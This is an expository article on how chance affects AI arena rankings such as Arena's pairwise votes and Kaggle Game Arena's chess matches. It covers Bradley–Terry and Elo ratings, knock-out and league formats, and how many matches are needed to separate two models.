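# Chance in AI arena rankings, and how many matches a reliable ranking needs

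## How AI arenas turn matches into ranks, and where chance enters

An AI arena is a platform or tournament that ranks AI models by their results against one another, two at a time, instead of by their scores on a fixed exam. In preference arenas, a visitor writes a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In other arenas, the models play chess, poker or another game, and the rules decide who won. Both strength and luck affect the results, so a published ranking can differ from the order of the models' real strengths. How much it is likely to differ depends largely on the number of matches. A match is a single comparison between two models, which can be one vote, one game or, in poker, one hand.

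The largest preference arena is Arena, at arena.ai, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. It had received more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Among arenas where models play games, Kaggle Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and Google's data-science platform Kaggle, has published the most useful detail about its procedures.

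### One vote on Arena

A user opens Battle Mode and types any prompt. Arena draws two models and shows both answers without names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the platform, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose pairs because a large crowd shares no grading scale, and voters don't need one to pick the better of two answers. Voters who could not decide could choose "tie" or "both are bad". After the vote, Arena shows the models' names and draws new models for the next prompt, as described in its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

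Arena still removes some of those votes before it scores the models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one filter that thins out very common prompts (around 10% of all votes) and another that discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4%). Since September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. The remaining votes go into one statistical fit, which gives each model a score. Some pairs of models meet more often than others, so the fit gives less weight to each vote on a frequent pairing. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model enters the leaderboard once its score has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes.

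### One game between two models

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how models play chess on the Kaggle platform. At each turn, the software sends the model a text with the current position and all the moves so far. The model must reply with one legal move in standard chess notation, without being given a list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the software reports only that the move was invalid and lets the model try again. The model loses the game if it fails four times in the same turn.

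In a finished game, a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. A single fit then turns all the results into ratings, much as Arena's does with votes.

### Win probability, the Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

Arena rankings depend on the win probability, p, which is the chance that one model beats another in a single match under stated conditions, such as a particular set of voters and prompts, or a game with particular rules. The margin, δ, is p minus one half. An upset is a match that the weaker model wins. A draw usually counts as half a win for each side, so p is strictly an average score. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a preference arena for AI-built computer games, counts both ties and "both bad" votes this way, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes "both bad" votes from its analysis of Arena data. The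 same votes can therefore produce slightly different win probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor one positive number, its strength s, and sets the probability that A beats B at

p = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A model of strength 3 thus beats a model of strength 1 in 75% of matches. In practice nobody knows the strengths, so a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes all the observed results together most probable. Because the strengths are fitted to every match at once, they also give a win probability for two models that have never met but share opponents. This method assumes that one number per model is enough, which rules out, for example, a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena's votes violate this assumption.

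The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses the same strengths in more convenient units. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus any constant. For a lead of d points the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Arena adds 1,000 to its scores, which Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest chess model at zero. A rating of 1,300 on Arena therefore has no relation to a rating of 1,300 in the chess ranking.

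| Lead in Elo points | Win probability | Margin δ | Upsets per 100 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.014 | 49 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 0.029 | 47 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.071 | 43 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.140 | 36 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.260 | 24 |

A model rated 20 points below another still wins 47 of every 100 matches between them, so leads that look solid on a leaderboard reflect small differences in win rate.

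"Elo" is also the name of an updating rule. After every match, online Elo changes both ratings by a fixed step size, K, times the difference between the result and the win probability that the ratings implied beforehand. With K = 20, when two equals play, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. A favourite with a 200-point lead gains only about 5 for a win. This score tracks a competitor whose strength changes, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it never converges, since the latest results always move it. Arena published Elo scores at first, then switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because, Chiang and colleagues write, the fit is better for statistical estimation.

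### What is random in a match

Chance affects a match in at least six ways. The first two apply only to voting, the last only to card games, and the others to both kinds of arena in some form.

- The prompt. One user wants a poem and the next wants a bug fixed, and a model that wins on poems may lose on bugs.
- The voter. People differ in taste, patience and knowledge. Arena's first 240,000 votes or so came from about 90,000 users.
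- The opponent. A model that happens to meet weak opponents will win more often. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this and a plain share of wins does not, which is why *3D GameDev Arena* publishes both.
- The model's own sampling. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and normally picks among the candidates at random, so the same prompt, or the same chess position, can bring a different reply the next time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran all models with their providers' default sampling settings.
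- Who moves first. The advantage varies widely between games, as Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, set out for the ten games now on the Kaggle platform. It is small in chess. In Four in a Row the first player can force a win. In Dark Hex, where each side tries to connect two edges of a board without seeing the other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The counterpart in voting is the side of the screen on which an answer appears.
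- The deal of the cards. In poker a weak player with good cards beats a strong one with bad cards. Kaggle replays each series of deals with the seats swapped, so that each model gets to play both sides. Some luck survives even so, because the two plays of the same cards soon diverge.

### Chance error and systematic error

Chance error is the part of a result that would change if the same contest were repeated. For example, a fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads exactly 50 times in only about 8% of attempts. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. For a share of wins in n independent matches, it equals √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the probability of winning each match, so halving it takes four times as many matches. For the fair coin, it is 5 percentage points after 100 tosses, 2.5 after 400 and 0.5 after 10,000.

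Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin 100 times and gets 55 heads. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed share, here from about 45% to 65%. If the 100 tosses were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the coin's true chance of heads. This one includes 50%, so the coin may well be fair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a refinement, the Wilson interval, which is more accurate when the win rate is close to 0 or 1. For 55 heads it gives almost the same range, 45% to 64%.

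Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the coin lands heads 55% of the time, which is how often a model with a 35-point Elo lead wins, and the tester calls it biased whenever the interval excludes 50%. With 100 tosses, that requires at least 60 heads, which happens only about 18% of the time. With 1,000 tosses, the power is about 89%. Finding no difference between two models in a small contest is therefore weak evidence that they are equal.

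The standard error formula assumes that matches are independent, like coin flips, but one person may cast many votes on Arena. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that the data do not identify the voter. A thousand votes from fifty people probably carry less information about the general public than one vote each from a thousand people.

Arena uses its confidence intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks, called the rank spread. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* prints an example from votes released in July 2025. Grok 4 had the third-highest score, 1093, with an interval from 1078 to 1108. Only the leader's interval lay wholly above that range,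 so Grok 4's best possible rank was 2. Seven of the other nine models in the printed top ten had intervals reaching above 1078, so its worst possible rank among these ten was 8.

Systematic error pushes all or most matches in the same direction, so playing more matches does not reduce it. For example, suppose two equally strong models play Dark Hex and the organiser always lets the same one begin. If the usual first-mover advantage holds, that model will win about 61.6% of the games and appear to lead by 82 Elo points. After 2,424 games, the 95% interval would run from roughly 60% to 64%, and a hundred times as many games would only narrow it around 61.6% instead of the correct 50%. Having the models take turns going first removes the error. Choosing the first mover at random turns it into chance error, which shrinks as more games are played.

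Some biases are harder to correct because someone has to notice them first. In May 2026 Arena reported two biases in votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Confidence intervals would not have revealed either bias. Arena added a term for each to its Bradley–Terry fit.

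### Three formats, and four meanings of "reliable"

In a knock-out, the loser of each contest leaves the tournament and the last competitor left wins. In an all-play-all, every model meets every other, usually many times. Continuous voting has no final round; models join and retire, and the platform recomputes the ranking as votes come in. Google used the first two formats for chess in August 2025. Eight models played a knock-out exhibition for spectators, while the official ranking came from an all-play-all, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced.

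Whether a ranking is reliable depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone choosing between two models needs only the right order of those two. Identifying the best model is harder, because it must be stronger than every rival. A company drawing up a shortlist needs the right top group but may not care about the order within it. Ranking every model in the correct order is the most difficult task.

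A ranking can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Plomecka and colleagues took a complete chess tournament of 18 models and 6,120 games and tested how much of its order would survive with only 1,462 games, spread evenly over the pairs. About 2% of the pairs came out in the wrong order, or roughly three pairs of 153. Yet the same five models came out on top in only 54.5% of the runs. (The complete tournament served as the truth in this test, although its own order must contain some chance error too.)

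Ranking a whole list correctly is harder than ranking two models. Kaggle's leaderboard had 39 models in November 2026, which makes 38 pairs of neighbours. If each pair had a 95% chance of being in the right order, and the errors were independent, the entire list would be right about 14% of the time. The chance for each pair is often lower than 95% because neighbours' ratings can be very close. Three models on the Kaggle list have ratings of 201.7, 201.4 and 201.4, and a lead of 0.3 points corresponds to a win probability of 50.04%. It would take millions of games to establish which of the three is strongest.

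## How often the best competitor wins a knock-out

A knock-out produces a winner after few contests. Each contest eliminates one entrant, so eight entrants need seven contests and 64 need 63, whereas an all-play-all of eight needs 28 if each pair meets once. But a single loss can eliminate the best entrant.

### Three wins in a row

In an eight-entrant bracket, such as the chess exhibition Google staged in August 2025, the champion has to win a quarter-final, a semi-final and a final. Suppose one entrant leads the other seven by the same amount and beats any of them with probability p. Its chance of winning the title is then p³. If all eight were equal, p would be 0.5 and the chance would be 12.5%. A lead of 20 Elo points raises p to 0.529 and the chance to about 14.8%, which means the best entrant would win only about 23 more titles per 1,000 tournaments than if all eight were equal.

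With a lead of 100 points, the best entrant's chance of winning the tournament is 0.640³, or about 26%. Each rival's chance is only 10.5%, so the best entrant is clearly the most likely champion.

Organisers can reduce the luck by making each contest longer. In a best-of-five, the first side to win three matches goes through. An entrant with a 100-point lead wins 3–0 with probability 0.262. It wins 3–1 with probability 0.283, because its one defeat can come in any of the first three matches, and 3–2 with probability 0.204, because two defeats can fall among the first four matches in six ways. Together that makes 0.749 for one contest, and 0.749³ is about 42% for the bracket. For any odd number of matches n, the chance of winning the contest is the binomial sum

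P = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), for k from (n+1)/2 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n matches the entrant wins. The formula pretends that the two sides always play all n matches, which is harmless because the extra ones cannot change the winner.

| Lead over all seven rivals | Single match | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 7 | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
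| 20 points | 15% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 22% |
| 50 points | 19% | 22% | 25% | 28% | 42% |
| 100 points | 26% | 35% | 42% | 48% | 75% |
| 200 points | 44% | 62% | 74% | 83% | 99% |

Longer contests greatly improve the best competitor's chance of winning a knock-out if its rating lead is large, but only slightly if the lead is small. In a best-of-21 bracket, which can take up to 147 matches, an entrant with a 20-point lead has only a 22% chance of winning the title.

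These figures ignore draws, which matters in a game like chess. Suppose half the games between the favourite and a rival are drawn. An average score of 0.64 then means 39% wins, 50% draws and 11% losses. If the two replay every draw until somebody wins, the favourite wins 78% of the decisive games. Its chance of winning a single-game bracket rises from 26% to 47%, but the bracket takes about twice as many games.

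The binomial sum also assumes that the matches within a contest are independent. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (Parshakov, 2026) estimates the correlation between rounds, ρ, at about 0.074 in professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. Teams buy weapons with money earned in earlier rounds, so a team that has just won a round is better armed for the next. With correlation ρ, n matches carry only as much information as n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones, so the 15 rounds of one half were equivalent to about seven independent rounds. If the matches in a best-of-21 were equally correlated, they would be equivalent to between eight and nine independent matches, and the 75% in the table would drop to roughly 50%. Matches that each start afresh should be less correlated than these rounds.

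Direct evidence on contest length is scarce, because sports rarely change it without changing something else. Tennis researchers have mostly simulated the effect. In one simulation that Parshakov cites, the weaker player won 20% of matches under the short Fast4 rules, 13% over three sets and 10% over five. Counter-Strike cut each half from 15 rounds to 12 in September 2023. Parshakov studied 72,576 maps (full games) from the four years around the change and found that first-half scores separated strong teams from weak ones about 10% less well afterwards, with a 95% interval from 1% to 18%. The shorter half alone should have reduced the separation by about 5%. But new game software arrived on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the shorter half.

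### Random draws and two bounds

Real fields are not made up of one leader and seven equals. Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, studied fields in which every entrant has its own Bradley–Terry strength, v, and the organisers draw the pairings at random in every round. Under these conditions the strongest entrant's chance of the title is at least

v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n),

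its share of the total strength in the field. The proof follows that share through the tournament. Each time entrants go out, the strongest one either goes out too, and its share falls to zero, or stays in and holds a larger share of what is left. Adler and colleagues show that on average the share never falls from one round to the next. At the end it is 1 if the strongest entrant has won and 0 if it has not, so its average at the end is the chance of the title.

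An entrant's chance of winning a knock-out is no higher than it would be if the entrant won every match with its average win probability against the field, because later opponents have survived earlier rounds and so tend to be tougher than average.

If four entrants have ratings spaced 100 points apart, the best leads the others by 100, 200 and 300 points. It holds 49% of the total strength, which is the lower bound on its chance of winning the knock-out. Its average win probability against the others is 0.75, and the chance of two wins in a row at that rate, 56%, is the upper bound. Its exact chance, averaged over the three possible draws, is 54%.

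The upper bound implies that an entrant that would lose more than half its matches against randomly chosen opponents has less than a 1-in-n chance of winning a knock-out with n entrants. Its chance is therefore lower than in a lottery, however the organisers arrange the rounds.

The shape of the bracket also affects the favourite's chance of winning. In a balanced bracket of eight, all remaining entrants play in every round. Another format plays one match at a time between two survivors drawn at random, so some entrants sit out while others are eliminated. Adler and colleagues prove that when all the rivals are equally strong, the balanced bracket is the best format for the favourite and one match at a time is the worst. They conjecture that the same holds for any set of strengths. The difference is small in a field of eight. A 100-point favourite wins 26.2% of balanced brackets and 24.5%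 of tournaments played one match at a time. Moving from single matches to best-of-three raises the favourite's chance by about five times that difference.

### Seeding and second chances

Organisers who have some idea of the competitors' relative strength can seed the bracket instead of drawing it at random. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) describes the standard seeding for eight, which puts 1 against 8 and 4 against 5 in one half, and 2 against 7 and 3 against 6 in the other. The top two seeds can then meet only in the final. In the four-entrant example, seeding pairs the best entrant with the weakest in the semi-final and raises the best entrant's chance of the title from 54% to 58%. A mistaken ranking that pairs the best with the second-best lowers that chance to 51%.

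How much seeding helps therefore depends on how accurate the ranking behind it is. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated several formats under six assumptions about win probabilities and found that seeding made only a marginal difference unless the organisers knew the true order unrealistically well.

In a seeded bracket of 16, it can be better to be seeded 10th or 11th than 8th or 9th (*Mapping Academic Sports Analytics*, 2026), because the winner of the match between seeds 8 and 9 normally meets the top seed in the next round. The design of the bracket can also noticeably change the favourites' chances. *A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup* (2026) proposes a bracket that keeps the strongest group winners apart for longer. In its simulations, the top four seeds' chances of winning the title shifted by up to 20% compared with FIFA's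 design.

Under double elimination, an entrant goes out only after a second defeat. Those who lose once drop into a second bracket, and the winner of that bracket must beat the unbeaten entrant twice in the final. In a field of eight, this raises the 100-point favourite's chance of winning the title from 26% to 32%, but takes 14 or 15 matches instead of seven. Best-of-three contests in an ordinary bracket raise the chance slightly more, to 35%, but take between 14 and 21 matches.

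Rennó-Costa (2026), in *Double elimination formats for a 64-team FIFA World Cup*, found a gain of similar size in a larger event. He simulated 10,000 World Cups in each format, with match results that depended on the teams' Elo ratings. The strongest team won 29.4% of tournaments with groups of four followed by a knock-out, which took 127 matches, and 35.0% of those with double elimination until the semi-finals, which took 125. But double elimination did not make up for random seeding in *ArenaRL* (2026), which used brackets to rank the outputs of an AI system. It ranked them less accurately than seeded single elimination did with about the same number of comparisons.

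An unseeded single-elimination knock-out did worst in ten of the 15 studies that Devriesere and colleagues tabulate on how well tournament formats find the best entrant or the right order. They also describe a study of Czech ice hockey in which the strongest team won the title 48% of the time when the league table decided it, and 39% of the time when play-offs followed. The play-offs added games but made the result less reliable, because they disregarded most of the information in the league results.

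Sziklai and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of matches, it is inefficient to have the same two entrants meet repeatedly. A best-of-21 does help the better side, but spreading those matches over more opponents would give more information. The most accurate format in their simulations was the Swiss system, in which nobody is eliminated and each round pairs entrants with similar scores.

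### Larger fields and a fixed upset probability

*Scaling in Tournaments*, by Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez, assumes that the weaker side wins any match with a fixed probability q, however wide the gap in strength. In a field of 2^k entrants, the champion must win k matches. The best entrant is the favourite in every match, so it wins the title with probability (1−q)^k, which falls as the field grows. The weakest is always the underdog and wins with probability q^k. With 64 entrants and q = 0.25, the best entrant has an 18% chance of winning the title and the weakest has a 1 in 4,096 chance.

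The model also predicts how good the champion will typically be. Entrants near the top of the field are favourites in nearly every match, so about 1−q of them survive a round that removes half of all entrants. Their share of the field therefore grows by a factor of 2(1−q) per round. After k rounds only one entrant is left, and it probably comes from a group that began as the top fraction

x* = [2(1−q)]^(−k) = N^(−β), with β = 1 + log₂(1−q).

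For q = 0.25, β is about 0.585. The typical champion of a 64-entrant knock-out then ranks around sixth, or in about the top 9%. With 1,024 entrants, it ranks about 18th, or in the top 1.7%. A larger field produces a champion that is better relative to the field but further from first place. If matches take place one at a time between random survivors, β falls to 1−2q, or 0.5 here, and champions are weaker. That agrees with the result of Adler and colleagues, who used a different model of upsets.

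Champions much weaker than the typical one are not especially rare in this model. For q = 0.25, the chance that the champion's rank is more than z times the typical rank falls roughly as z^(−1.7), so doubling z cuts the chance to about 30% of its previous value. Statisticians call this slow decline a heavy tail. In an all-play-all league, the corresponding chance falls far faster, as exp(−c·z²) for some constant c, according to *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012).

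The difference arises because a weak team needs less luck to win a knock-out than a league. In a knock-out of 64 teams, it needs six upsets. In a league of 64 where every pair meets once, the weakest team can expect about 16 wins and the best about 47, with a standard error of about 3.4 on each total. To win the league, the weakest team would have to be lucky throughout the season.

In a league, the difficulty is separating the teams at the top. Ben-Naim and Hengartner, in *How to Choose a Champion*, worked out how long a league must be for the best team to reliably finish first. Suppose there are N teams and the weaker team wins each game with probability q. After each team has played t games, teams in neighbouring ranks differ by t(1−2q)/(N−1) expected wins. This gap grows in proportion to t, while the chance error in a team's wins grows only as √t. The gap becomes as large as the error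 after about N² games per team, or about N³ games in the whole league, ignoring constant factors.

Ordinary leagues are much shorter than N³ games, where N is the number of teams. If every pair meets once or twice, each team plays about N or 2N games, and roughly the top √N teams have a realistic chance of finishing first, or four teams in a league of 16. Even with N³ games, the best team finished first in only 70% of simulated leagues with q = 0.25. For ten teams, N³ is 1,000 games, or about 22 for each pair. Ben-Naim and Hengartner reached the same 70% with less than a tenth of the games by holding a preliminary round and letting only the leading teams play on.

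### Do upsets depend on the gap in strength?

The fixed q simplifies the algebra, but Ben-Naim and his co-authors call it "a very significant assumption". American college basketball provides a direct test. The men's national championship divides 64 teams into four groups, and a committee seeds each group from 1 to 16. Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez found that 27.5% of 1,680 games in this tournament were upsets.

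If that rate applied whatever the gap, the 16th seeds should have won about 43 of their 156 first-round games against top seeds between 1985 and 2024. They won two, according to BracketOdds, a University of Illinois website on the tournament. The 15th seeds won 11 of their 156 games against second seeds, where a fixed rate would again predict 43. These shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. The fixed-q model had already shown signs of fitting these data poorly, because the researchers had to lower q to reproduce how often each seed won its group. They lowered it to 0.22 in a simulation of the real schedule, and to 0.175 in the simpler theory with a random schedule.

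Other sports show similar results. Rennó-Costa grouped World Cup matches since 1994 by the difference in the teams' Elo ratings and found that the stronger side won more often as the difference grew. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a model that distinguishes upsets that happen because two competitors are close in strength from upsets that can happen however much stronger the favourite is. They found little evidence of the second kind in most sports and games, but they did find it in many social hierarchies, where even a clear underdog sometimes wins a challenge for dominance.

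The largest test of the alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, comes from baseball. *Understanding Baseball Team Standings and Streaks* (Sire and Redner, 2008) fitted the model to 163,674 major-league games from 1901 to 2005. It assumed that team strengths were spread evenly between a lowest value and 1, and adjusted only the lowest value. The model reproduced the average record at each place in the table and how much that record varied from season to season. It also passed a more demanding test on groups of three teams. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating C multiplied by the odds of C beating B must equal the odds of A beating B. Real seasons are too short to show this exactly, but they deviated from it just as simulated Bradley–Terry seasons of the same length did.

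Baseball data are little help in choosing between the two models, however, because a fixed q also reproduces the spread of win percentages well. The teams are close in strength, so q varies little. The models differ more when the gaps in strength are wide. If the weakest of eight entrants trails each rival by 300 Elo points, it wins a single-match knock-out 0.3% of the time under Bradley–Terry, but 4.7% of the time with a fixed q of 0.36. The heavy tail of weak champions therefore comes partly from assuming a fixed q. A fixed q also gives the best entrant the same chance against the second-best as against the weakest, so it understates upsets at the top of the field when the leading entrants are only a few points apart and their matches are much closer to coin tosses.

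The estimate of N² games per team is more reliable because it depends on how close the teams are in strength, not on a constant upset rate. Sire and Redner obtained the same growth from the Bradley–Terry model. To put neighbouring teams in the right order, they require each team to play many more games than (N/(1−x))², where N is the number of teams and x is the strength of the weakest relative to the strongest. For the eight-team baseball leagues of 1901–1960, with x at about 0.3, this gives 131 games, and they judged the 154-game season just long enough. With 30 teams and their later estimate of 0.435 for x, it gives about 2,800 games, while the season has 162.

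### What the sporting record shows

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, measured upset rates in more than 300,000 league games. They counted an upset whenever the winner had the worse record at that point in the season, and counted a draw as half an upset. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, instead estimated the better team's chance of winning from betting odds.

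| League | Games behind the upset rate | Upset rate (Ben-Naim and colleagues) | Better team's median chance (Lopez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English football | 43,350 | 45.2% | not studied |
| Major League Baseball | 163,720 | 44.1% | 56% |
| National Hockey League | 39,563 | 41.4% | 57% |
| National Basketball Association | 43,254 | 36.5% | 67% |
| National Football League | 11,770 | 36.4% | 64% |

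There are so many games that chance error hardly affects the upset rates, and even for American football the standard error is below half a percentage point. The definition of an upset matters more. A quarter of the English football matches ended in draws, and leaving those out would lower the rate from 45.2% to about 43.6%, just below baseball's. By these figures, English football and baseball are both less predictable than basketball, but which of the two is less predictable depends on how draws are treated.

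A team's record also doesn't perfectly reflect its strength. When the better team has the worse record and wins, the method wrongly counts an upset, which pushes the measured rate towards 50%. Ben-Naim and colleagues checked for this by leaving out games between teams with similar records, and then the first half of every season. Each step changed the rates by less than one percentage point on average. These checks make a large distortion less likely but cannot rule one out, because records partly reflect luck even late in a season. The rates also combine close and lopsided pairings, and do not account for which team was at home.

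Estimates based on betting odds don't depend on league tables. Lopez and colleagues collected odds for about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016, converted them into win probabilities and confirmed that teams won about as often as the odds implied. They then estimated each team's strength week by week, removed the home advantage and simulated games between randomly chosen teams. The median chances in the table correspond to Elo leads of about 42 points in baseball, 49 in hockey, 100 in American football and 123 in basketball. These median chances are within four percentage points of those implied by the upset rates.

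The estimate defines the "better team" as the one with the higher probability of winning that particular game. If the betting odds are wrong about a team, so is the estimate. It also pairs teams at random, whereas the late rounds of a knock-out bring together strong teams that are closer in strength. The favourite's chance of winning is therefore probably lower in a final than in a typical league game.

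Lopez and colleagues also simulated play-offs, with the 16 strongest teams of each league in a seeded bracket of best-of-seven series. The seeding predicted the outcome fairly well in basketball and barely at all in baseball. Baseball would need series of about 75 games to make its play-offs as predictable as basketball's. The binomial sum gives a similar answer. A team that wins 67% of its games wins a best-of-seven 83% of the time, and a team that wins 56% needs a best-of-75 to reach 85%.

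Even over a long league season, the strongest team often fails to finish first. Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues simulated seasons using each league's actual numbers of teams and games and its measured upset rate. The strongest team finished with the best record 45% of the time in basketball and between 30% and 32% of the time in the other three American leagues. These simulations use the fixed q, so its errors affect their results. For European football, Parshakov cites an analysis that applied a different method to 7,240 matches in seven leagues. It estimated a 34% probability that luck determines the champion over a 38-match season.

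## How many matches it takes to separate two models

Finding the stronger of two models is simpler than sorting a whole field in a league or a knock-out. The two models play each other n times, and how large n must be to show which is stronger depends mostly on how close they are in strength.

### The formula for one pair

Suppose model A beats model B with probability ½ + δ and there are no ties. When δ is small, the standard error of A's share of wins after n matches is about 0.5/√n.

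The tester first needs a rule that seldom declares a difference between equal models. If the models are equal, A's share falls within 1.96 standard errors of one half in 95% of contests. Declaring a difference only when the share falls outside that range therefore limits false alarms to 5% of such contests. The test is two-sided because either model may be ahead.

The test must also catch a real difference. A's observed share scatters around ½ + δ, and 90% of the time it lands no more than 1.28 standard errors below that value. The power is therefore 90% if ½ + δ lies 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold, which means

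δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

For a lead of 10 Elo points, δ is 0.0144 and the formula gives about 12,700 matches. The standard error is then 0.44 percentage points, and the threshold is a win rate of 50.87%. On average, the stronger model should win 51.44% of the matches, or roughly 365 more than its rival.

| Lead in Elo points | Win probability | Matches for 80% power | Matches for 90% power | Matches for 99% power |
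|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 37,900 | 50,700 | 88,700 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 | 22,200 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 510 | 900 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 130 | 230 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of matches needed, because the standard error must also halve, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of matches, n. For leads of up to about 100 points, the 90% column is close to (1,126/d)², where d is the lead. Conversely, n matches are enough to reliably detect a lead of about 1,126/√n points, which is 36 points for 1,000 matches and 11 for 10,000.

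The formula needs a value for δ before anyone has measured it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends the same formula for human votes and suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In its example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full study would need about 731. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%, which is consistent with anything from a deficit of 50 rating points to a lead of almost 150. A small pilot can reveal a huge lead, but it is too imprecise to determine how many votes a small lead would require. It is safer to decide how large a lead would matter in practice and calculate the number of votes needed to detect it.

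### Power, ties and repeated votes

A test with 80% power needs a quarter fewer matches than one with 90% power, and a test with 99% power needs three-quarters more. The tester must also fix the number of matches in advance, because someone who checks after every match and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

A buyer who has to pick one of the two models anyway needs fewer matches. If the buyer takes whichever model won more matches, a model with a 10-point lead comes out ahead 95% of the time after about 3,300 matches. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) uses a general bound for this case. The chance that the better of two competitors fails to win the majority of n matches is at most e^(−2nδ²), where δ is the amount by which its win probability exceeds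 one half. The bound is conservative, giving 7,200 matches where 3,300 are enough, but in both calculations the number needed is proportional to 1/δ².

Ties are common in preference arenas. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of Arena votes in which roughly 30–40% were draws. How ties affect the number of matches needed depends on how the lead is defined. If 35% of matches are ties and a 10-point lead describes only the decisive matches, the tester needs 12,700 decisive matches, or about 19,500 in all. If the lead describes the average score, with a tie counted as half a win, about 8,200 matches are enough. The second total is lower because ties pull the average score towards one half, so a given average score implies a wider margin in the decisive matches.

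Separating two models takes the same number of matches whether ties are dropped or counted as halves, provided that the standard error is right. If ties count as halves and make up a share t of n matches, the standard error of the average score is 0.5√(1−t)/√n, which is smaller than the 0.5/√n for coin tosses. In one of Lee's comparisons, counting ties as halves raises the requirement from 186 votes to 300. That calculation overstates the number of votes needed because it shrinks the margin but keeps the standard error of a coin toss.

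*Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, a blog post about early Arena votes, contains a different counting error. Of 321 votes between GPT-4 and Claude-v1, 37% went to GPT-4, 30% went to Claude-v1 and 33% were ties. The post scores each model +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, then compares the two lists of scores. It reports a p-value of 0.0265, which would mean that equal models produce a difference at least this large only 2.65% of the time. That figure matches a test that treats the two lists as independent. But each list is the other with the signs reversed, so the test counts every vote twice. Counting each vote once gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is no longer significant.

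It is less clear whether closely rated models tie more often. Tang and colleagues found that ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest requests, but that the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Lee compared pairs of models instead of single votes and found a median tie rate of 21% in near-even pairs, against 11% overall. If that pattern is general, the pairs that need the most decisive votes also lose the most votes to ties.

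The formula assumes that all votes are independent, but repeated votes by one person are not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed an Arena log that identifies voters by network address. They could follow 24,508 identifiers for a month or longer, and some of these had more than one vote on the same pair of models. If each person casts m votes and those votes have correlation ρ, the required number of votes is multiplied by 1 + (m−1)ρ. With 20 votes per person and a correlation of 0.05 (illustrative, not measured), the requirement rises from 12,700 votes to 24,700.

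Repeated prompts are a smaller problem on Arena, where nearly every vote on a given pair of models uses a new prompt. Lee found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt changed the standard errors by less than 0.1%, but this check could not detect correlation between votes by the same voter.

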